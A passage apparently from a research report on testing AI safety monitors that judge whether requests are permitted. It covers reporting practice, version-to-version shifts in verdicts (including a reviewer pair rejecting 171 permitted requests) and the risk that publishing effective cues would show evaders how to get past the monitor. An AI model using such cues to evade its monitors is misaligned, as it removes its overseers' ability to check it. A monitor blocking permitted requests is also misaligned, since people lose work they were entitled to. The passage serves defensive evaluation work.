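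For monitors that are supposed to check permission, the report should give results with the permission present, with it removed, and with it replaced by an unsupported claim. It should list denials separately from unreadable replies. For the edited items, it should name who checked the labels and give the number of edits that failed. Ravuru and Srivastava released their reviewer's judgment of every edit, so others can dispute individual judgments.

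Verdicts on individual items are worth publishing because totals can hide changes between versions. When Jing and colleagues added Safeguard as a second reviewer after Qwen3.5-27B, the pair no longer approved the one forbidden request, but it rejected 171 permitted requests the first model had approved. In another comparison, a new reply format made a monitor accept some permitted requests it had previously blocked and block others it had accepted. Because each update can change what a clearance rests on, the developer would have to repeat the tests every time.

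Publishing the full list of effective cues would show evaders how to get past the monitor. A developer could instead publish the counts and give the items only to an independent tester. The tester would also need to run new items through the monitor at its deployed threshold, because the developer's list contains only cues that the developer thought of or its program generated.
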